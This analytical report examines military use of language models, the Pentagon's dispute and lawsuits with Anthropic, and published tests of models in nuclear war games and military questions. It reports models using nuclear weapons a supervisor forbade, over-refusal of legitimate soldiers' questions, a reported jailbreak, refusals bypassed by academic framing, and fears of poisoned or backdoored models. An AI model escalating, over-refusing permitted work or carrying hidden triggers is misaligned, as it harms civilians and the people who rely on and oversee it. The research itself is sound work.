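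Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are easier to interpret. The division that helps teams apply the guidelines had authority to hire 10 people in 2023, but by February 2026 it had filled three posts and was unlikely to fill the rest. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to address this but had not acted on it by 22 October.

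Two earlier reviews point to weaknesses in how the department learns from testing. In December 2025 GAO found that the department's policies for most weapons spending largely left out good practices such as involving testers early and collecting users' feedback repeatedly. The policies for buying software did better, which is encouraging for language models. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, published in April 2026, recommended that the department and three other agencies systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases. Until they do, a command that has worked out how to test a language model for its own work has no regular way to pass the method on to the next buyer.

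### When the government was more cautious

In June 2026 the two sides swapped positions. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that suspended access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers.

According to Anthropic, the government believed it knew of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around the training and safeguards that stop it from helping with dangerous requests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the order followed concerns that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised with the White House. Anthropic replied that the risks were no different from those of models already on the market, and that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users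 (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*).

Neither argument, as reported, included a measurement. To judge the danger, an outsider would need to know how often the method worked, what it got the model to do, and whether rival models would do the same. Anthropic's comparison with other models is relevant, because withdrawing one of several equally dangerous products achieves little. But Anthropic was losing sales every day its models were off, so it had a strong incentive to see the flaw as minor. The government's reported source was a company that hosts Claude and sells its own AI models. That makes independent testing more valuable, though the warning could still be correct.

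The ban did not last, at least for some foreign users. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 in July, according to its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5 in November. The models' return does not show whether the jailbreak was as serious as the government thought.

The case was about misuse by outsiders, so it provides little evidence about whether Claude could identify targets reliably. But it shows that a developer is not always more cautious than the government. Anthropic accepted the loss of a military contract over one limit, but when another threatened its whole commercial business, it argued that the risk was ordinary. The government had objected to the possibility that Anthropic might cut off a model during an operation. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president had told agencies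 to ensure that no company could disable an AI system they depend on. A week later the government made Anthropic cut off America's allies, some of whom were using Mythos to find security flaws in critical systems.

### The British process

The UK Ministry of Defence's main AI policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), covers AI throughout the ministry's work. It therefore applies to a model that ranks targets for an analyst, whether or not anyone would call that model a weapon, and so avoids the largest gap in the American directive. This broad scope also makes the ministry's definition of an autonomous weapon less important. The ministry declined to adopt an official definition after a House of Lords committee called for one in 2023.

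Each part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. Project teams assess the ethical risks and gather evidence that the system is dependable, from planning to retirement, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. In the American system, by contrast, the most senior officials review only certain autonomous weapons, so a decision-support tool may never reach them, however many strikes it influences.

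Britain is also bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon, "means or method of warfare" would be unlawful. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. A "method of warfare" might include a new way of choosing targets with software. However, legal reviewers consider whether a lawful use is possible and do not measure how often a model makes mistakes.

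JSP 936 has some of the same weaknesses as the American rules. It sets no general failure rate, and the ministry can change it without asking Parliament. It also covers everything from office assistants to targeting tools, which could spread expert staff thinly. If the ministry buys an American model, its testers will know no more about the training data than the Pentagon's do. The ministry would also have to plan for losing access to the model, because the June order made no exception for allied governments.

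## What has been measured about models in military tasks

Much of the public evidence on how language models handle military tasks comes from universities, think tanks and small companies. Researchers there test commercial models on scenarios they can publish, so they can't examine Claude Gov or use images from a secret sensor. They have still found several ways that models fail, though the failure rate can vary greatly between experiments.

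### Nuclear crisis games

A model that advises a government in a crisis might recommend more force than the situation calls for. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested this by having models run invented nations in a war game. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a later study of 12 newer models with similar results, including nuclear strikes that a supervisor had forbidden.

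In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in a more elaborate game. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

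In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
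| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice but did not choose it either time. To imitate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more drastic one, and this turned GPT-5.2's final warning in one game and its nuclear campaign in another into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. No model chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession, and models that backed down only reduced their level of violence.

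GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Its win rate against the other models was 0% in the open-ended games and 75% in those with a deadline. A tester who saw only the open-ended games would have thought it almost too timid. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the deadlines were part of the stories. But real crises often have deadlines, so a test without one could miss the behaviour that matters most.

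The rules probably explain some of the escalation. After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Escalating therefore helped a model win. Real leaders also have to think about deaths, their allies and what happens after the war, none of which counted towards victory in the game.

The sample is also small. Each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. Claude never reached all-out war in its 14, but by the rule of three, its true rate of doing so could still be as high as about 20%.

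### The same model in different tests

Two other nuclear experiments also tested GPT-5.2, so comparing them can show how much the results depend on the test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by two international relations experts. About half were crises in which the model had to pick one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

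The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers about crises. Nearly all of these were threats. No model chose nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on the last move of a ten-round board game. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory with no retaliation. The instructions said that the model's leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. GPT-5.2 launched almost every time, even when it was already winning, while Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when it was already ahead.

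| Test | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Payne, open-ended games | 17% of games |
| Payne, games with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues, multiple-choice questions | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent, last move against an opponent that cannot retaliate | 93% to 100% of runs |

A long game gives a model more chances to use nuclear weapons than a single question does, but this explains only part of the difference. Payne's deadline games lasted about 11 turns on average. If GPT-5.2 had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn, it would have used them at least once in

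1 − (1 − 0.02)¹¹ ≈ 20%

of those games, and it used them in all of them.

The experiments measure GPT-5.2 together with its instructions, its options and the rules for winning, so they don't give commanders an escalation rate for the model itself. A command that wants a model's advice in a crisis would have to test the model with the command's own instructions and documents, which Jensen and colleagues also recommend. The results show that a model can be restrained in one test and launch almost every time in another, so a reassuring result from a developer's own test may not hold in a headquarters.

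Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players or experts face the same choices, so it is also hard to say how much of this behaviour is a fault. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and others, which Jensen and colleagues cite, compared models with national security experts in a war game between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', but they also changed with the scenario.

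### Different answers to the same question

An officer who asks a model for advice usually sees one answer and can't tell whether the model would repeat it. When Jensen and colleagues asked models the same crisis question five times, all five answers matched for 43% of prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers all matched for 72% of prompts, and DeepSeek-V3.2's for 25%. For about a quarter of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

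Some of this variation came from the researchers' settings. They shuffled the order of the options on each run and used a temperature of 1, which lets a model pick its words partly at random. A military user could lower the temperature, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that models varied even at a temperature of zero. One likely cause is that a server groups requests differently depending on how busy it is, which slightly changes the model's arithmetic.

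That study ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, five times each. To measure consistency, it calculated

(2p − 1)²

for each task, where p is the share of runs in which the model succeeded, and took the average. A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a model that succeeds half the time scores 0. Succeeding in four runs out of five, which sounds respectable, scores only 0.36.

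The models came out between early 2024 and mid-2026. Later models were much more accurate than earlier ones but only slightly more reliable overall, and hardly more reliable on the general assistant tasks. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways to attempt a task. Most models handled tool failures and changes in data format well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. That weakness is worrying for an army, where thousands of people will phrase the same request differently.

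These were civilian tasks, such as changing an airline booking, so the scores don't apply to targeting. But the causes of the variation are unrelated to airlines, and there is no obvious reason why results wouldn't also vary on military tasks.

The customer service test also shows how hard it is to write a good test. It originally had 50 tasks, and other researchers found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answers in the key. Models looked more overconfident on the full set than on the remaining 26 tasks, because the test marked some of their correct answers as wrong. A few thousand mislabelled drone images would distort a military test in the same way.

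Consistency doesn't make a model safe either. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers to the crisis questions but chose to use nuclear weapons more often than any other model.

### Longer tasks and higher reliability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how the length of a task, meaning the time a human expert takes to do it, affects a model's chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which it is predicted to succeed four times out of five. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

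In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 14.5 hours and an 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert about an hour. METR (2026) then corrected a mistake that had raised the 50% estimates for recent models. The correction lowered them by at most 20%, so the 50% estimate for Opus 4.6 would still be about 11 times the original 80% estimate.

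A weapon that failed one time in five would be useless, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. Extending the curve through the two February estimates gives a 99% horizon of about nine seconds. That shouldn't be taken as a measurement of Claude, because nobody has checked whether the curve holds that far out. It does show that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to how a model performs at the reliability a weapon needs.

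METR found that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and varied from run to run on the rest. A tester can find the tasks a model always fails by trying each task once. The tasks with varying results are more dangerous for a buyer, because a model can pass the test and then fail on the same task in use.

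*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November, using new tests that include much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models are still improving exponentially on some tasks but remain weaker at judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Developers can train a model to code by checking automatically whether its program works. Deciding whether a building is still a barracks is harder to train for, because the right answer may take weeks to establish or never become known.

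### Inputs that change the answer

An enemy who knows what a model will read can try to change its answers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* did not test deliberate attacks, but the nuclear experiments show that a small change in the input can be enough to change a model's answers.

In the board game, Touchent found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs when it was already winning. Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised this to 93%. With the same English prompt but an instruction to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37% of runs. Neither instruction added any information about the game. With 30 runs in each condition, differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

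Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on the victims. Claude's reasoning in Japanese often mentioned moral costs that were not in the prompt. In the English runs where Claude was already winning, it launched in only 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral language, but in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Touchent's explanation remains a guess because outsiders can't inspect the training data, though Anthropic could. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, showed no such effect.

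How a question is presented can also affect whether a model answers. Several models refused when Touchent asked them directly about using nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A developer that tests refusals only with direct questions could therefore overestimate how reliably its models refuse.

The effects were smaller in the multiple-choice test. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. This raised the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, and had no clear effect on the other five models. Changing which country the models advised had a larger effect. They chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This difference may be reasonable, since countries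 have different nuclear doctrines.

An opponent's behaviour can also mislead a model. In one of Payne's games, Claude was close to victory with one turn left before the deadline. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, which Claude treated as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then escalated much further than Claude had predicted and won. Gemini made a similar mistake in another game, even though its reasoning had included the possibility that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike. Armies have always used feints against human commanders, but an enemy who can obtain the same model can rehearse a feint against it thousands of times in advance.

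None of these experiments measured how often an enemy could plant a false report in a working military system and get the model to treat it as true. That rate would depend on the model and on which documents reach it, so the developer and the military would have to measure it together.

### Refusals

Published refusal rates range from almost nothing to almost everything, depending on the questions. The highest come from FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. US Army veterans, one of whom had served 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that a model might consider unsafe. The researchers put them to 31 general-purpose models and 3 military ones. These are some of the results:

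| Model | Answered | Refused | Evaded the question or returned nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 33.5% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2% | 45.1% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |

The department excluded Anthropic for being too restrictive and took on more of OpenAI's models, yet in this test OpenAI's commercial model refused far more often than either of Anthropic's. The models the department uses may behave differently, but a strict usage policy evidently doesn't mean a developer's models refuse more. A model that refuses a lot also isn't necessarily cautious. GPT-5.2 refused nearly all of the veterans' questions but launched nuclear weapons nearly every time in Touchent's board game.

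The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models, so they have a commercial reason to make refusals look like a serious problem. They conclude that armed forces need specially trained models, but they also report that one of their own military models, built on an open OpenAI model, refused 96.7% of the questions. A company distorting its results would probably have left that out.

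The bigger limitation is that the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse. If such questions made up 1% of what soldiers ask, a model that refused 95% of them would refuse only about 1% of all requests. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of how well models handle military rules, found refusal rates of 1.7% or less. Those refusals tended to come on questions where an answer mattered, such as whether troops may open fire or how to treat detainees.

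### Knowing the rules and recognising the target

*ARMOR 2025* also measured how often 20 models answered its questions correctly. Their average accuracy ranged from 81% to 95%, and the best models got about one question in 22 wrong. Two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, tied for first place, ahead of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5. The best models may have been close to the highest score the test allows, or newer models may not be better at answering these questions.

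A model can state a rule correctly and still misapply it because it misidentifies an object. For example, it may state that an ambulance is protected and then identify one as a troop carrier. ARMOR 2025 would not reveal this mistake, and neither would the nuclear games, in which the scenario describes the situation to the model.

The most useful figure for this dispute would be how often a frontier model picks the wrong target in realistic conditions, but none appears to be public for Claude. Outsiders have to look to combat for evidence about targeting.

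### AI in the war with Iran

The US military has publicly confirmed that it used "a variety of advanced AI tools" against Iran to sort through large amounts of data, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the military relied on Palantir's Maven system to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. The military struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

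Reports differ on what Claude did within Maven. The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to find points of interest for intelligence officers. The difference matters for judging Claude's reliability, because nobody can calculate a model's error rate without knowing which decisions it made. In practice, though, the difference may be small if an officer under pressure treats a point of interest as a target.

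The number of strikes does not measure Maven's accuracy. Calculating how often Maven was wrong would require knowing how many of its suggestions were mistaken, including those that officers rejected, and the department has not released that number. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

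### The Minab school strike

On 28 February, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and most of the people they killed were children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

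The best-supported explanation is that the military used old information. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base, and its building had been inside the base until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website. Just Security cites several news outlets as reporting that a preliminary military inquiry traced the error to outdated target coding at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which keeps records of foreign military sites.

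Years before the strike, a military analyst recorded that the site looked different, but the people who planned the attack missed the note, partly because the computer systems that held the information were not connected. The Decoder attributes this account to the Los Angeles Times.

Whether AI contributed is still disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same view from its sources. But in September, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review had found several causes, including staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in an openly partisan newsletter, summarises Bloomberg's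 report. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

The two accounts may be compatible. An old record could have caused the mistake, and reliance on AI could have meant that fewer people spent time examining the site and had a chance to notice the playground. The officials who spoke in March also did so long before the review was complete. But only the Pentagon can confirm what its review found. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress have said that the officer in charge submitted a first version in April and that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has held it since. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. The review was still unpublished in late October.

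Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would probably not have prevented the strike, because officials describe Maven as decision support. Better knowledge of Claude might not have helped either. If a database lists a school as part of a naval base, a model that reads the database perfectly will repeat the mistake. Testing Claude might not reveal that one record was ten years out of date.

### Whether human reviewers catch the mistakes

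People often accept a machine's advice without checking it properly, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The Patriot crews in 2003 are one example. The experiments on language models described above can't show how strong this tendency would be among officers, because no officer decided whether to act on the model's answers. Jensen and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

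*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* points out that AI coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because a programmer reviews the code. Human review is less reassuring in targeting. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works before anyone depends on it, but an officer can't try out a strike first and has to judge the target from images and records, some of which the software has already used.

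In a hypothetical case, software proposes 13,000 targets and 1% of them, or 130, are wrong. If reviewers catch 90% of the wrong ones, 13 mistaken strikes go ahead. But catching 90% depends on the reviewers seeing something that the software missed. When the mistakes come from outdated records that both the software and the reviewers rely on, the reviewers may catch hardly any.

Something like this seems to have happened at Minab. According to Semafor, satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Even careful reviewers could therefore have approved the strike.

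The pace of the campaign is weaker evidence of careless review. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers can work in parallel and may have checked many of the targets before the war. If each target took one person 30 minutes, 21 people working without breaks could have checked them all in a day. The department could settle the question by releasing how long reviewers spent on each target and how many they rejected. A very low rejection rate could mean either that the software is excellent or that reviewers are not checking its output.

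Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. AI verification could work well if the software compares each record with recent images, a tedious job that people tend to skip. It would achieve much less if it used the same records as the software that proposed the target.

### Who can find each failure

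Outsiders with no special access found several of these failures, which weakens the idea that only a developer can know where its model goes wrong. The developer is still better placed to explain why a failure happens. The failures closest to an actual strike depend on sensors, records and reviewers that only the military can examine.

| Failure mode | Developer | Military | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
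| Recommending too much force in a crisis | Can test for it with invented scenarios | Can test for it with its own plans and officers | Found it in games, but can't test the systems in use |
| Giving different answers to the same question | Can find it by repeating its tests | Can find it by repeating its own questions | Found it in commercial models |
| Changing its answer with the wording or language | Can find it and look for the cause in the training data | Can find it, and knows how its staff phrase requests | Found it in commercial models |
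| Believing false information planted by an enemy | Can test general forms of the attack | Can test it with the documents the model will read | Can test commercial models only |
| Refusing legitimate requests | Can find it in commercial models, but relies on customers' reports for Claude Gov | Can see it in daily use | Found it in commercial models |
| Identifying the wrong target | Can test with public images and whatever the military shares | Can test with its own sensors and check strikes afterwards | Can test with public images only |
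| Reviewers approving a wrong target | Can't see the reviews | Can find it by adding known mistakes to exercises | Depends on leaks and official findings |
| Relying on outdated intelligence | Can't see the records | Had an analyst's note about Minab, but missed it | Found the changes at Minab in public images after the strike |

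## What the courts decided about reliability and trust

The judges in Anthropic's lawsuits had to decide whether the government could lawfully treat the company as a security risk. That depended mostly on whether the department could trust the people who train Claude, not on how often Claude fails.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth's determination of 3 March relied on two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2010, covers the department's national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers federal agencies' information technology more generally. Both allow the government to exclude a supplier to reduce "supply chain risk", but they define the term differently.

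| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Where Anthropic had to sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of being notified |

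Challenges under the 2018 law must go to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard the challenges to the section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's announcement. The section 4713 case went to three D.C. Circuit judges, Gregory Katsas, Neomi Rao and Karen LeCraft Henderson.

On 26 March, Lin suspended the measures before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It thought a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than keeping judges out of decisions about the military's AI supply during a war.

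### The Michael memorandum

The government's entire written case for the designation was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced it. The department's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, said reorganisations had moved the work to his office.

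He claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that Claude might "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He also claimed that nobody can fully inspect such a model, so it might contain hidden biases or backdoors, meaning secret ways to control it.

Michael then explained why the risk had become unacceptable during the negotiations. He said Anthropic had insisted on limits beyond the law, had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", had been hostile in the press, and had questioned one use of its technology. All four complaints are about the company's conduct rather than how well Claude works.

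The government's technical claims failed in the litigation because a Claude model does not change after delivery and Anthropic cannot access it. On 17 March, Michael still declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government eventually told Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

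The remaining fear was that Anthropic would "poison" a future version by secretly training it to misbehave. The department had checked its existing Anthropic software for malicious changes and did not claim to have found any. Lin also relied on the department's practice of testing each new model before use, and the government gave her no evidence that these tests were inadequate.

That was enough to decide the legal point, but tests offer less protection than her ruling might suggest. If a fault appears in one prompt in 1,000, a test of 1,000 independent prompts will miss it with probability

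(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A deliberate fault would be harder to find. A developer might train a model to fail only when a prompt names a particular operation, and testers who never typed that name would miss the failure. But any developer could do this, so it does not explain why the department singled out Anthropic. The government said it did so because it no longer trusted the company.

### Judge Lin's ruling

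On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She read section 3252 as a law about covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. She wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on terms.

She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. Much of the evidence came from officials' own statements. Hegseth had attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology" when he announced the designation, and Michael had counted its statements to the press as part of the risk. No one in government had called the two limits a danger in the about two years they had been in place, and Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute became public.

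The government replied that it would have made the same designation if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin pointed to the government's own filing, which said that Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If that was the danger, signing the contract would not have removed it, so the refusal to sign could not explain the designation. This is a strong reply to the government's argument in court, but weaker evidence of what officials were thinking in February, because Hegseth's ultimatum had allowed Anthropic to avoid the consequences by signing.

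Lin concluded that the security rationale appeared to be a pretext. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which made little sense if he thought the company was a saboteur. Michael had called the company an unacceptable threat, then told Amodei two days later they were "very close" to a deal. By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

At the hearing on 30 July, which Parloff (2026) covered in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, the court asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The government's lawyer would not say yes or no. In her ruling, Lin treated this answer as an example of where the argument from lost trust could lead.

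But she did not give Anthropic a right to have its limits respected. She wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". If it had only ended the contract and bought from OpenAI, Anthropic would have had much less to sue over. Anthropic also lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit's majority

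The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the department on 25 September. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk under section 4713. The majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, on occasions when those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and on a dispute about Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Katsas wrote that the dispute had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform "as needed and intended".

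The case depended heavily on the word "manipulate". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took it to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Under these definitions, a developer that trains a model to refuse a task manipulates the product to deny a function. CCIA, a technology trade association, backed Anthropic in the case, but it quotes the opinion at length.

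Anthropic's motives therefore did not matter to the majority. It had no reason to doubt that they were noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also answered the point that delivered models are static, saying that Anthropic trains every new version and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

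The department will need new versions, but it decides when to install each one. The majority's point therefore shows that the department depends on Anthropic's future choices, as it would on any developer's, but not that Anthropic could surprise a commander in the middle of a battle.

The majority's definition also covers every other leading developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, OpenAI manipulates its product too. The secretary still has to find that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But these conditions may not restrain the secretary much, because the majority gave the department more deference on questions of national security.

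### Judge Henderson's dissent

Whitford (2026) reported that Henderson called the department's actions a "spectacular overreach" when the court heard the case on 19 May. Her dissent was about what Congress meant by "manipulate". She argued that the word, which ends a list including "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", should have a similar meaning. CCIA quotes her as saying that the law is aimed at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

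Anthropic had told the department about its limits before the department used the model. Henderson concluded that Congress did not mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The Clearinghouse, an online database of court cases, says she found that Anthropic did fit the definition of a supply chain risk, but she wrote the opposite.

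The law's wording partly supports each side. Congress put "maliciously" beside only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others do not all require malice. It also wrote "any person" in 2018 where the 2010 law has "adversary", but that change widens the group of people the law covers and is little evidence of what conduct it covers. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

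Henderson also warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Suppose a developer finds that its model is unreliable in smoke, confusing ambulances with troop carriers, and trains the next version to decline the task. The majority's reading would let the secretary treat this precaution as a supply chain risk. To avoid that, a cautious company might put a warning in the manual instead of changing the model.

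### The same facts in two courts

According to Bot Mutiny, the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower section 3252. The two readings of the statutes can therefore both stand, but the courts' conclusions about what the evidence showed and what the Constitution required are harder to reconcile.

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals to government users | Anthropic fixed the one case in the record, and nothing suggests malice | They show that Anthropic's restrictions can stop government work |
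| The questioned operation | One executive asked a question and Anthropic took no further action | It gave the department reason to doubt that Claude would perform |
| Less intrusive measures | Nothing shows that the department considered any | Hegseth could make a clean break and avoid a slow review of every use |
| Notice to Anthropic | The department should have given it first, because nothing was urgent | The department could give it afterwards, because it had to move quickly |
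| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive | Anthropic had refused an essential contract term |

Lin and the majority read Claude's 2025 refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) differently because they were answering different legal questions. Lin was looking for sabotage, so she asked whether Anthropic had meant to obstruct the agency and whether the agency had complained. The majority needed to know only whether a restriction had stopped Claude from doing something a government user wanted.

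The CDC incident is weak evidence about the department's own system because the agency was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov. It is better evidence that a trained restriction can block legitimate work without anyone intending it.

The evidence about the overseas operation is weaker, consisting of an Anthropic executive's question to a software vendor. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit's opinion mentions press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the capture of Maduro, as well as Anthropic's suggestion that the episode was a misunderstanding. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

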